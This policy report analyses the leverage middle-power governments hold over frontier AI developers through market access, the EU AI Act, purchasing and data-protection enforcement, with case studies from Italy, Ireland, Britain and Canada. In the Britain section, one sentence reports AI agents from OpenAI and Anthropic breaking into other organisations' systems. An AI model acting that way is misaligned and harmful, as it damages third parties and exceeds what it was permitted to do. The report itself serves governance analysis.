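# What leverage middle-power governments have over frontier AI developers

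## What counts as leverage over an AI developer, and who might have it?

Leverage over an AI developer is the ability to change what it does by making a promise or threat that the developer believes. A small number of companies, almost all in the United States or China, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Other governments have to deal with models built elsewhere, and they carry part of the risk, because a model that helps criminals break into computer networks works as well against a hospital in Leeds or Toronto as against one in Texas. Some of these governments also have things the companies want, such as customers, electricity, land, medical data and skilled people.

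A government with leverage can ask a developer for safety terms and investment terms. Safety terms oblige the developer to reduce serious risk, for example by letting a public body test a model before its release or by reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Investment terms give the government money, jobs, offices, data centres or cheap access to models. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes two arrangements of the second kind: a very large AI campus that France is building with an Abu Dhabi investment fund and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's offer of its models to leading British universities. Neither arrangement makes any model safer, though both may be worth having.

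### The developers and the states without one

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind began as a London start-up but has belonged to Google, a Californian company, since 2014. Meta and xAI are also American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers.

Frontier AI development is much more concentrated by country than by firm. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the industry's supply chain, used data from the research group Epoch AI to count 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and everyone else 17. Akimitsu also applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares, on which a single supplier scores 10,000 and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index was about 490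 across firms in 2025 and, on provisional figures, above 5,500 across countries by 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States and China, which also control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. A government that falls out with one developer can therefore buy from a rival, but the rival will usually also be under American or Chinese jurisdiction.

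Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power", and variously use military strength, regional influence and conduct in multilateral bodies as criteria. Writers on AI have often meant the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) instead defines a middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models and what they must demonstrate. This report uses that definition, which includes Kenya and Nigeria. A test of wealth would exclude them, although both are drafting demanding rules for AI providers.

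The twenty jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Schwab and colleagues counted a state as hosting a frontier developer if any company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from Californian law. On outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had not done so, but one much larger training run could move either country out of the group. Members vary widely on a composite score of economic weight, resources, diplomacy and similar measures, from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. Outside the EU, none of them imposes a binding evaluation requirement on model developers.

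### The bargain in numbers

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) starts from the idea that power is the ability to get somebody to do what they would otherwise not do. The target can still refuse, so it will comply only if complying leaves it better off than refusing, a condition the paper calls the participation constraint. Threats help meet this condition by making refusal worse, and promises by making compliance better. The paper's examples are mostly great powers, because they habitually press companies and governments beyond their own borders. A middle power that wants something from a Californian company is attempting the same thing with fewer means.

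For an AI developer the condition can be built up in four steps. Let B be the yearly value to the developer of whatever the state can withhold. The developer could replace some share of that value elsewhere; call this share s, so that its real loss would be (1 − s)B. The state might not go through with the threat, so the developer multiplies the loss by p, the chance that it would. Finally it compares the result with C, the yearly cost of the term the state wants, and accepts if

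p(1 − s)B > C

Suppose, hypothetically, that a state can withhold business worth $500 million a year to a developer. The developer could replace 40 per cent of that business and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state would act. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.6 × $500 million, or $90 million a year, so it would accept a safety term that costs $50 million a year and refuse one that costs $200 million. If it were certain that the state would act, its expected loss would be $300 million and it would accept both. It would accept the $200 million term only if it thought the chance that the state would act was above two thirds.

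The left-hand side of this inequality is close to what *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) calls micro power, the largest private cost that a state can make a target accept. The paper's model sets p at one by assuming that the state will do what it threatens, but middle powers can seldom count on that.

The arithmetic leaves out how other governments' demands affect C. A developer that expects twenty governments to copy a term will count the cost of all twenty, and may refuse a term that would be cheap if only one government required it. Conversely, a company that has already set up incident reporting for one government can extend it to the next at little cost. The threat must also be conditional, because a developer that suspects the state will close its market whatever happens gains nothing by giving way.

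### Why a developer might not believe the threat

A government that blocks a model also harms itself, because its own companies, hospitals and ministries lose access. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that almost every state outside the United States and China gets its frontier AI through foreign firms' cloud services and programming interfaces. These states have few good substitutes at home. A state will therefore carry out its threat only if that costs it less than the term it wants is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government values a testing agreement at $120 million a year in reduced risk. If blocking the model would cost its own users $200 million, the government won't do it, and a developer that can do the sum will set p near zero. If blocking would cost $40 million, the developer has reason to worry. The developer will rarely know either the agreement's value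 to the government or the cost of blocking, so p is a guess.

Punishing a developer that has refused a term does not by itself secure that term. The state accepts a loss now in the hope that the developer will resume negotiating, or that other companies will take its next threat more seriously. Clayton and colleagues treat this second motive as the main solution to the credibility problem, because a state that deals with many targets over many years has a reputation to protect and may rationally accept a loss today to preserve it. By that reasoning, threats from the European Commission, which supervises many technology companies under several laws, should be more credible than those from a government conducting a single negotiation.

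Research on sanctions gives the general picture some support. The empirical study *Success of economic sanctions threats* found that threats succeed much more often as the economic cost to the target rises. Threats also do better relative to imposed sanctions when the target is more certain of the sender's resolve and when the sender's leaders would suffer politically at home for making an empty threat. These findings are about states threatening other states. A company has no territory or voters to defend, so it might give way sooner, but it might also find it easier to leave.

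### Five tests for an asset

The inequality and the argument about p give five tests for anything a government might offer or withhold: how much the developer values it, how easily the developer could replace it, whether the threat to withhold it is credible, whether the government itself controls it, and whether the government can use it more than once.

None of the other factors can make up for low value (a small B). *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026) concludes that most threats are not powerful and most industries are not strategic. Price can be a poor guide to an asset's value, which is better measured by what the developer would lose without it. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price adds only 0.1 per cent to that cost, but losing the input altogether may stop production. Akimitsu's example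 is gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China and makes up a negligible part of the cost of the chips that need it.

Even a valuable asset can give a state little leverage if the target can replace it. According to *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a state holds a chokepoint only where supply runs through a single conduit it controls, so a target can defend itself by diversifying. Leverage is far from proportional to the share of supply a state controls. Clayton and colleagues argue in their 2026 overview that controlling 95 per cent of an input gives much more power than controlling 85 per cent, because at 85 per cent the target has other suppliers to turn to. In the model in their 2025 paper, the loss from a cut-off of a service such as payments grows with log(1/(1 − Ω)), where Ω is the share of the target's spending on that service that goes to suppliers under the threatening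 state's control. A rise in Ω from 85 to 95 per cent adds more than nine times as much to the loss as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. The simple factor (1 − s) doesn't capture this curve, and it probably overstates the leverage of states with a modest share of any input.

Refusing to buy similarly gives a country less leverage when the seller can find other buyers. Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas did less damage than their designers hoped because China and India bought so much of it. When a German company cancels an AI subscription, the developer can't redirect that sale to Brazil as an oil exporter could, unless it is short of computing power and has customers waiting. A national market may therefore be easier to replace in years when computing power is scarce.

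A state's threat to withhold something from a developer is credible when the state would lose less by withholding it than it would gain from the term it wants. In practice, this depends on whether the developer can see that the state would cope with the loss.

Control is easy to overlook because ministers often speak of a country's assets as if the government owned them. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) shows that a state needs two things to exploit a hub in an economic network: legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The United States and its allies had both in financial messaging, so they could gather information from the network and cut countries off from it. The United States also had jurisdiction over the internet and could collect information from it, but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be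 excluded. For AI, this test separates assets that a government can itself grant or refuse, such as a licence, from those that belong to hospitals, universities or people free to take a job abroad.

The Dutch company ASML passes the replaceability test because it is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it may still give the Netherlands limited leverage over AI developers. ASML sells to chipmakers rather than AI developers, so restricting its sales would hurt the chipmakers first. The Netherlands is also not alone in deciding how to use this leverage. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* observes that the United States can press ASML directly or press the Dutch government to restrict its exports.

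Carrying out a threat builds a state's reputation for following through, but it also teaches the target to prepare for the next one. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers. Liu (2026) cites this as a warning in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. After the sanctions that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014, Russia developed a domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which softened the much larger sanctions of 2022. Clayton and colleagues expect promises to provoke less of this preparation than threats do, because a target that refuses a promise is left no worse off. Some assets can be used as leverage only once. A state that has sold a site cannot threaten to withhold it next year, and data that a company has copied are hard to take back. A benefit that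 the state provides year by year gives it leverage for longer. *Using the carrot as the stick*, a study of American foreign aid, argues that an existing aid relationship makes a donor's threats both costlier and more believable, since the donor has aid it can stop.

### When investment uses up the asset

A government that wants both jobs and safety from the same developer has to use the same limited leverage to get them. In the invented example, the developer would accept terms costing it up to $90 million a year in return for the asset. If the government first asks for an office and a training programme that cost the developer $60 million, the developer will accept only $30 million more, so it will refuse the $50 million safety term that it would have accepted before.

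Investment does not always cost the developer anything. If a company is eager to build a data centre, asking for one leaves the government's full $90 million of leverage intact on paper. The deal can still weaken that leverage by lowering p. Once the government has signed the power contract and announced the jobs, it can withhold the electricity only by breaking its word and losing the jobs. If the developer's estimate of p falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as a result, the government again has only $30 million of leverage. It can avoid this by writing the safety term into the same contract, so that the supply of power depends on the developer meeting that term.

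*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* models a similar choice, in which a dominant state can use its power over foreign firms to demand money or a change in their conduct. When that power is relatively low and the firms' conduct does the state serious harm, it uses all its power to change their conduct and demands no money. By the same reasoning, a middle power that had little leverage and cared mostly about safety would not ask for any investment. Few governments can focus so narrowly on safety, because jobs and growth help them win elections.

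Combining assets is a partial solution. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes power that comes from coordinating threats across separate economic relationships, so that a target that refuses a demand in one loses in all of them. A state with a useful market, spare electricity and good medical data could in principle use all three to back a single demand. It would need a negotiator with authority over the energy ministry, the health service and the competition regulator at once, but most democracies make regulators independent to prevent anyone from having that authority.

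## How far can market access and regulation move developers?

A government can set conditions for selling in its market and exclude companies that break them. The strength of this threat depends first on how much developers earn there, and they publish little about those earnings.

### What the markets are worth

Anthropic, which filed to list its shares in October 2026, has disclosed the most. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. About a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short wire item that appeared almost a month before the public filing. That is roughly $1.5 billion from all foreign countries together. The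 item gives no separate figures for the EU, Britain or Canada, but none of them can have accounted for more than that total. If the foreign share held steady, revenue from outside the United States would have been about $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable breakdown. The EU's Digital Services Act requires it to publish user numbers, and it reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. Many of those people pay nothing, so the figure is a poor guide to revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about 29 per cent of its $350 billion revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024. Most of that came from advertising, and Alphabet does not report its revenue from Gemini models by region.

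Revenue can also overstate what a developer would lose by leaving a market. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of about 8 per cent. Suppose, in the absence of a real figure, that the EU provides 15 per cent of those sales. At the second quarter's pace and margin, leaving the EU would cost Anthropic about $7 billion a year in revenue, but only about $580 million in profit if it could shed every cost of serving its European customers.

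Anthropic could not cut many of those costs quickly. It has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total for computing power over periods running as late as 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Unless other customers were waiting for the capacity Europeans had been using, Anthropic's loss would be much closer to the $7 billion.

Those three cloud companies also make a ban easier to enforce. Sales through them, billed to customers' existing cloud accounts, made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. All three have large European businesses that they would not want to endanger by selling a model the EU had banned.

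Anthropic may be more willing to give up sales than most listed companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic's board must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. That duty could also make Anthropic more willing to accept safety terms.

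### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each such company must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of freely licensed open models are exempt from some of these requirements.

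The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, poses such risk. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any risks found. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

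A voluntary Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to examine four dangers in particular: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, they have two days to report the incident. When the Commission published the signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

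Meta remains bound by the Act, but it can show compliance in another way. Signing the code gives a company limited legal protection because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, only harmonised European standards create a formal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet written one for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that have not signed it. The most detailed safety terms any middle power has obtained therefore bind only the companies that agreed to them.

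Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider. If the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model itself, through an interface or with access to the source code. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or order its withdrawal or recall. Before taking any of these measures, it may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments and the Commission can make them legally binding. The Commission can therefore bargain over safety terms, knowing that it can issue an order if they don't agree. It sent out requests for information in late August, within weeks of gaining these powers. Such requests are an easy first step, and they give a developer little reason to think that the Commission would remove a model from the market.

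Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of revenue is about $138 million for Anthropic (2025) and would be $10.5 billion for Alphabet (2024) if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover. Developers that belong to large companies would then face the largest maximum fines, because the fines would be calculated partly on revenue unrelated to AI.

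Exclusion from the market would hurt a company like Anthropic, at least, much more than a fine, but it is also much less likely. The following comparison uses the invented 15 per cent again and assumes that Anthropic could replace 40 per cent of its European business elsewhere. A 2 per cent chance of a year's exclusion would then have an expected cost of $7 million if Anthropic lost only profit, or $84 million if it lost the full revenue. A 30 per cent chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of about $41 million. A developer might therefore take a remote prospect of exclusion as seriously as a likely fine.

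The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that the EU will use its powers against frontier developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that political pressure makes enforcement fragile and that repeated delays have already weakened the AI Act. The delays mostly concern high-risk applications such as hiring software, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. But the Commission has not yet shown that it would accept the political consequences of restricting a leading American model.

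### One model or one set of papers?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies find it easier to follow them everywhere than to run separate operations for Europe. If the effect holds for AI, the EU can improve the safety of models used in Lagos or Toronto without any other government's agreement.

Privacy law is the usual precedent. Companies rebuilt their data storage and consent systems to meet the EU's data protection regulation, and after that, running a second, laxer system elsewhere made little economic sense. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is different because a developer can pay for the expensive part, training, once, then sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents. For example, it can give European customers a full risk assessment and other customers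 the minimum at little extra cost. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk might force changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those rules early enough to affect the model's design.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that this exception covers the whole safety chapter of the Code. The chapter's measures apply to models rather than to the products built on them, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so in practice a signatory will follow the Code worldwide.

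Each argument seems to be right about some of the measures. A developer can't protect a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, against theft in one country alone, because a copy stolen from a server in Oregon is just as usable in Europe. Filtering training data is equally hard to limit to one country, since a model trained without material on dangerous viruses lacks that knowledge wherever it is used. Testing is harder to classify. A developer needs to test a model only once, and everyone benefits if it fixes the problems it finds, but it can withhold the results from any government not entitled to see them.

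Other safeguards are easy to vary by region. Many developers run separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and they can make these stricter for European accounts. They can also delay a risky product in Europe while selling it elsewhere. Developers send incident reports to whichever authorities have a right to them. So the EU can raise the security and basic safety of a model for everyone, but the information a government would need to check the developer's claims stays largely in Brussels.

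It is harder to tell how much of this the EU caused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had policies for testing dangerous capabilities before the Code existed, and signing may have turned existing practice into a promise that regulators can check. California now has a frontier model law too, but its definitions of harm differ from the EU's (Gomez et al., cited in Schwab et al.), so a report written for one authority may not satisfy the other. Where the two laws overlap, the EU's demand adds little to a developer's costs, so a smaller threat from the EU can be enough to make the developer comply.

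### Products kept out of Europe

Developers can in turn threaten to withhold products from Europeans. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised privacy questions. Anthropic released its chatbot in the EU in May 2024, ten months after its American and British launch. OpenAI left the EU and Britain out when it released its video generator Sora in December 2024, then added both within three months. Apple, which is not a frontier developer but distributes AI widely, held back its iPhone AI features in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed EU competition rules.

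In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. Its licences for later versions barred European companies from using those models directly, although Europeans could still use other firms' products that contained them.

Four of the five companies came back within a year, presumably because they wanted the customers. The exception, Meta, was giving its models away. It earned nothing directly from the European companies that downloaded them, so it lost little by refusing. A government has little to withhold from a company in that position. All these decisions predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence of how developers will respond to a demand for safety terms.

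These cases do show that delaying a product is much easier than banning one. A company can postpone a European launch on its own and reverse that decision a month later. To ban a product, the Commission has to gather evidence, hear the company's defence and expect a challenge in the EU's courts. European businesses that would lose access are also likely to complain to their own governments, which makes a ban politically harder. But postponing one feature costs a developer far less than leaving the EU, and none of these companies withdrew their main business from Europe. Regulators therefore have good reason to expect late launches, but much less reason to fear an exit.

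### Rules outside the EU

Few other middle powers have laws that would let them make such demands. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of their twenty jurisdictions for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three subjects and eleven on all four, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

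Governments have also defined general-purpose AI mostly in guidance and strategy documents rather than in binding rules. Of the 101 relevant instruments, 42 defined it or something close to it, including only five of the twenty binding ones. Nearly half of the provisions on risk assessment put the duty on a public authority rather than a company, and fewer than a quarter required anyone to share the results with a named authority. Only the EU and South Korea had binding rules in force that required AI providers across the economy to assess such risks.

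Binding rules elsewhere usually apply to companies that a regulator already supervised. An Australian online safety standard applies to suppliers of internet services, and a Brazilian resolution governs how courts use AI. Such rules give a state some leverage, because it can stop its own banks or courts from using a product. They are less useful for obtaining safety terms, because a bank cannot test a model before release or secure its weights.

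The mapping covers what legal texts require rather than what companies and officials do, and it leaves out defence. Its categories draw partly on EU law, and the paper acknowledges that this helps explain why the EU scores best. That bias matters less for the 22 per cent figure, because that figure depends on whether a provision is binding.

### Britain and Canada

Britain has no law for frontier models and leaves AI mostly to sector regulators. Its regulators cannot test a system before release or stop the release if the risk is unacceptable, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with the developers' consent.

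The UK government promised greater safeguards in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to strengthen protections, and would look at ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans included no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. She noted that even the reporting duty might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack. Without a legal duty, developers have little to fear from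 a minister's warning. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government had also rejected a power to switch off models in an emergency.

A cross-party committee of MPs has asked for much more. It took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October and then questioned company representatives (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report of 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, verify developers' safety claims, require incident reports or halt deployment.

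A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It could enforce a ban on sales in Britain directly, but it could pause a training run in California only by threatening the company's British business.

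Using OECD estimates, the committee calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A developer could reasonably doubt that ministers who expected such gains would carry out a threat to block the technology. The threat is more credible against a single developer than against the whole industry, because rival models would still be on sale.

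Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, set out four safeguards before another committee on 30 November, though not as a formal reply to the report. He wanted people to keep control of AI systems, developers to disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts to assess how companies manage those risks, and the public to benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating models. He hopes countries will agree on safeguards at the G20 summit Britain will host in November 2027. The committee behind the report had warned against letting international talks delay protection at home. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027.

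Canada came closer than Britain to a general AI law, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, complained in 2026 that Canada was promoting itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative without a functioning AI law. It blamed a consultation that industry dominated. It also cited a count of 260 complaints by American technology lobby groups to US trade negotiators about other countries' digital rules, with Canada among the most frequent targets. Schwab and colleagues found Canadian provisions on three of their four subjects, but none on reporting serious incidents.

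Either government can use its purchasing power without a new statute. The think tank suggests that public purchasing rules could require AI suppliers to allow audits, and a ministry can refuse to buy from a company that declines. The government controls its own purchasing, but its leverage is limited by how much the public sector spends.

A law that copied part of the EU's could go further while adding little work for developers. Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter already write a risk report on each model for the AI Office. Britain or Canada could require the same report as a condition of sale, and refusing would save a signatory almost no work. Developers can vary their paperwork by country, so they need not send the report to a government that does not require it.

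## Has data protection enforcement changed how AI is trained?

Years before the AI Act existed, European authorities could order a company to stop using personal data to train AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. A language model's training data contain much of this, including newspaper reports, family photographs and forum posts. Any company that offers services to people in the EU, even one based abroad, needs one of six legal grounds to use such information. If it has none, a national authority can fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or restrict or ban the processing. Britain kept a near copy of the law when it left the EU.

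One of the six grounds is consent, but a developer that has copied much of the public web can't ask everybody mentioned on it. Developers therefore mostly rely on another ground, legitimate interest, which requires them to pass a three-step test.

### How the legitimate-interest test works

The national authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at Ireland's request, explains how to apply the test to AI. A developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly defined and real. Building a chatbot to help users can count. The developer must then show that it needs the personal data and has no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest, which depends partly on what those people could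 reasonably expect. Someone who posts under her own name on a public page has more reason to expect her data to be used this way than someone whose neighbour has written about her.

A developer that might fail the last step can add safeguards. It could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, skip websites that object to automated copying, or let people opt out without giving a reason. It could also give people time to object before using a new dataset. These safeguards count in the developer's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

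The opinion also covers models whose developers have already broken the rules. An authority can order the developer to delete the data it used unlawfully or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. Losing a frontier model would hurt a developer badly, but the order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem instead. A developer therefore has little reason to expect that it will have to delete its model.

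Models sometimes memorise personal data and can reproduce them. If such a model was trained unlawfully, authorities should count that against a developer that relies on legitimate interest to justify running it. Another company that deploys the model also has to check its origins, particularly if an authority or court has found a violation. A developer could therefore lose European business customers after a ruling against it. The developer can avoid these consequences by making the model anonymous, meaning that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. If running the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even if the training was unlawful.

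### Italy's cases against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT after press reports of a technical fault on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI's leaders met the authority on 5 April and then offered in writing to cooperate. The Garante cited the concrete measures OpenAI was willing to take as a reason to reconsider the ban in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and then suspended the ban on conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, added age checks and let people keep their data out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

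OpenAI had little Italian revenue to protect. It later said a €15 million fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy for the relevant period, which puts that revenue below €1 million. But authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany were opening their own investigations that spring, so OpenAI risked losing much more than the Italian market. The changes also took relatively little work, because none required OpenAI to rebuild the dataset behind models it had already trained.

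In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI after finding, among other violations, that it had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had failed to report the March 2023 data breach. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and promised to appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

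On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the alleged violations and nine months before the Garante fined the company. The judge held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, even for violations that had already ended. The Garante wanted to read the court's reasoning before deciding whether to appeal.

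*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal critique of the ruling, doubts that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If it can't, no authority can, and a developer could launch a product unlawfully and escape punishment by opening an office before regulators reach a decision. The other national investigations into ChatGPT's launch had produced no final decision by the time the Rome court ruled. The judge noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures in an emergency, so Italy could probably repeat its 2023 ban if the case were urgent, even though it lost the fine.

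The Garante also keeps its full powers over companies with no European base. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, about €158,000 and gave it 120 days to comply, according to Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori*. The company had not properly told Italians, including people with no account, that it might use their online data to train its models. It had also let a user who claimed to be 15 open an account, despite a minimum age of 16. Character Technologies is not a frontier developer, and a fine this small would matter little to one.

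The Garante used much the same power against the Chinese developer DeepSeek as it had against OpenAI, but obtained much less. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante banned it from processing Italians' data. The ban was still in place in March 2026 and had largely shut DeepSeek's service out of the Italian market, but there is no sign that it changed how DeepSeek trains its models. OpenAI sold subscriptions in Europe and wanted to grow there, whereas DeepSeek gives its models away and apparently thought keeping Italian users was not worth the trouble of complying.

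### Ireland's dealings with Meta and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Apple, Google, Meta, X and OpenAI because their European headquarters are there. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted that December. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on what its models could reveal.

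These changes affected the training data directly, but the delay probably did little to hold back Meta's models, since the company released several new ones during the pause using other data. European posts may be useful for teaching models local languages and customs, but Meta could evidently do without them for a year. The DPC had influence because Meta wanted to use the posts eventually and to keep running its social networks in Europe without a legal fight.

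X was less willing to cooperate. It had switched on a setting that let it train its chatbot, Grok, on users' posts unless they objected. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the Irish High Court under a law that allows it to seek an urgent order to "suspend, restrict or prohibit" processing (Silicon Republic, *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order*, 2024). X called the request unwarranted but agreed within days to suspend the processing. In September it made that commitment permanent, and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

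The undertaking covered only data that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so it was narrower than a ban on training with European posts (Law Society of Ireland, *X halts data processing for AI model*, 2024). X told users they could still control how it used their data through a privacy setting (Euronews, 2024). The campaign group noyb thought the DPC had settled for too little and filed complaints in nine EU countries.

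In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. The inquiry was still open when the DPC published its annual report for 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. The DPC had stopped one use of the data within days, but after many months it had not decided whether such training was legal.

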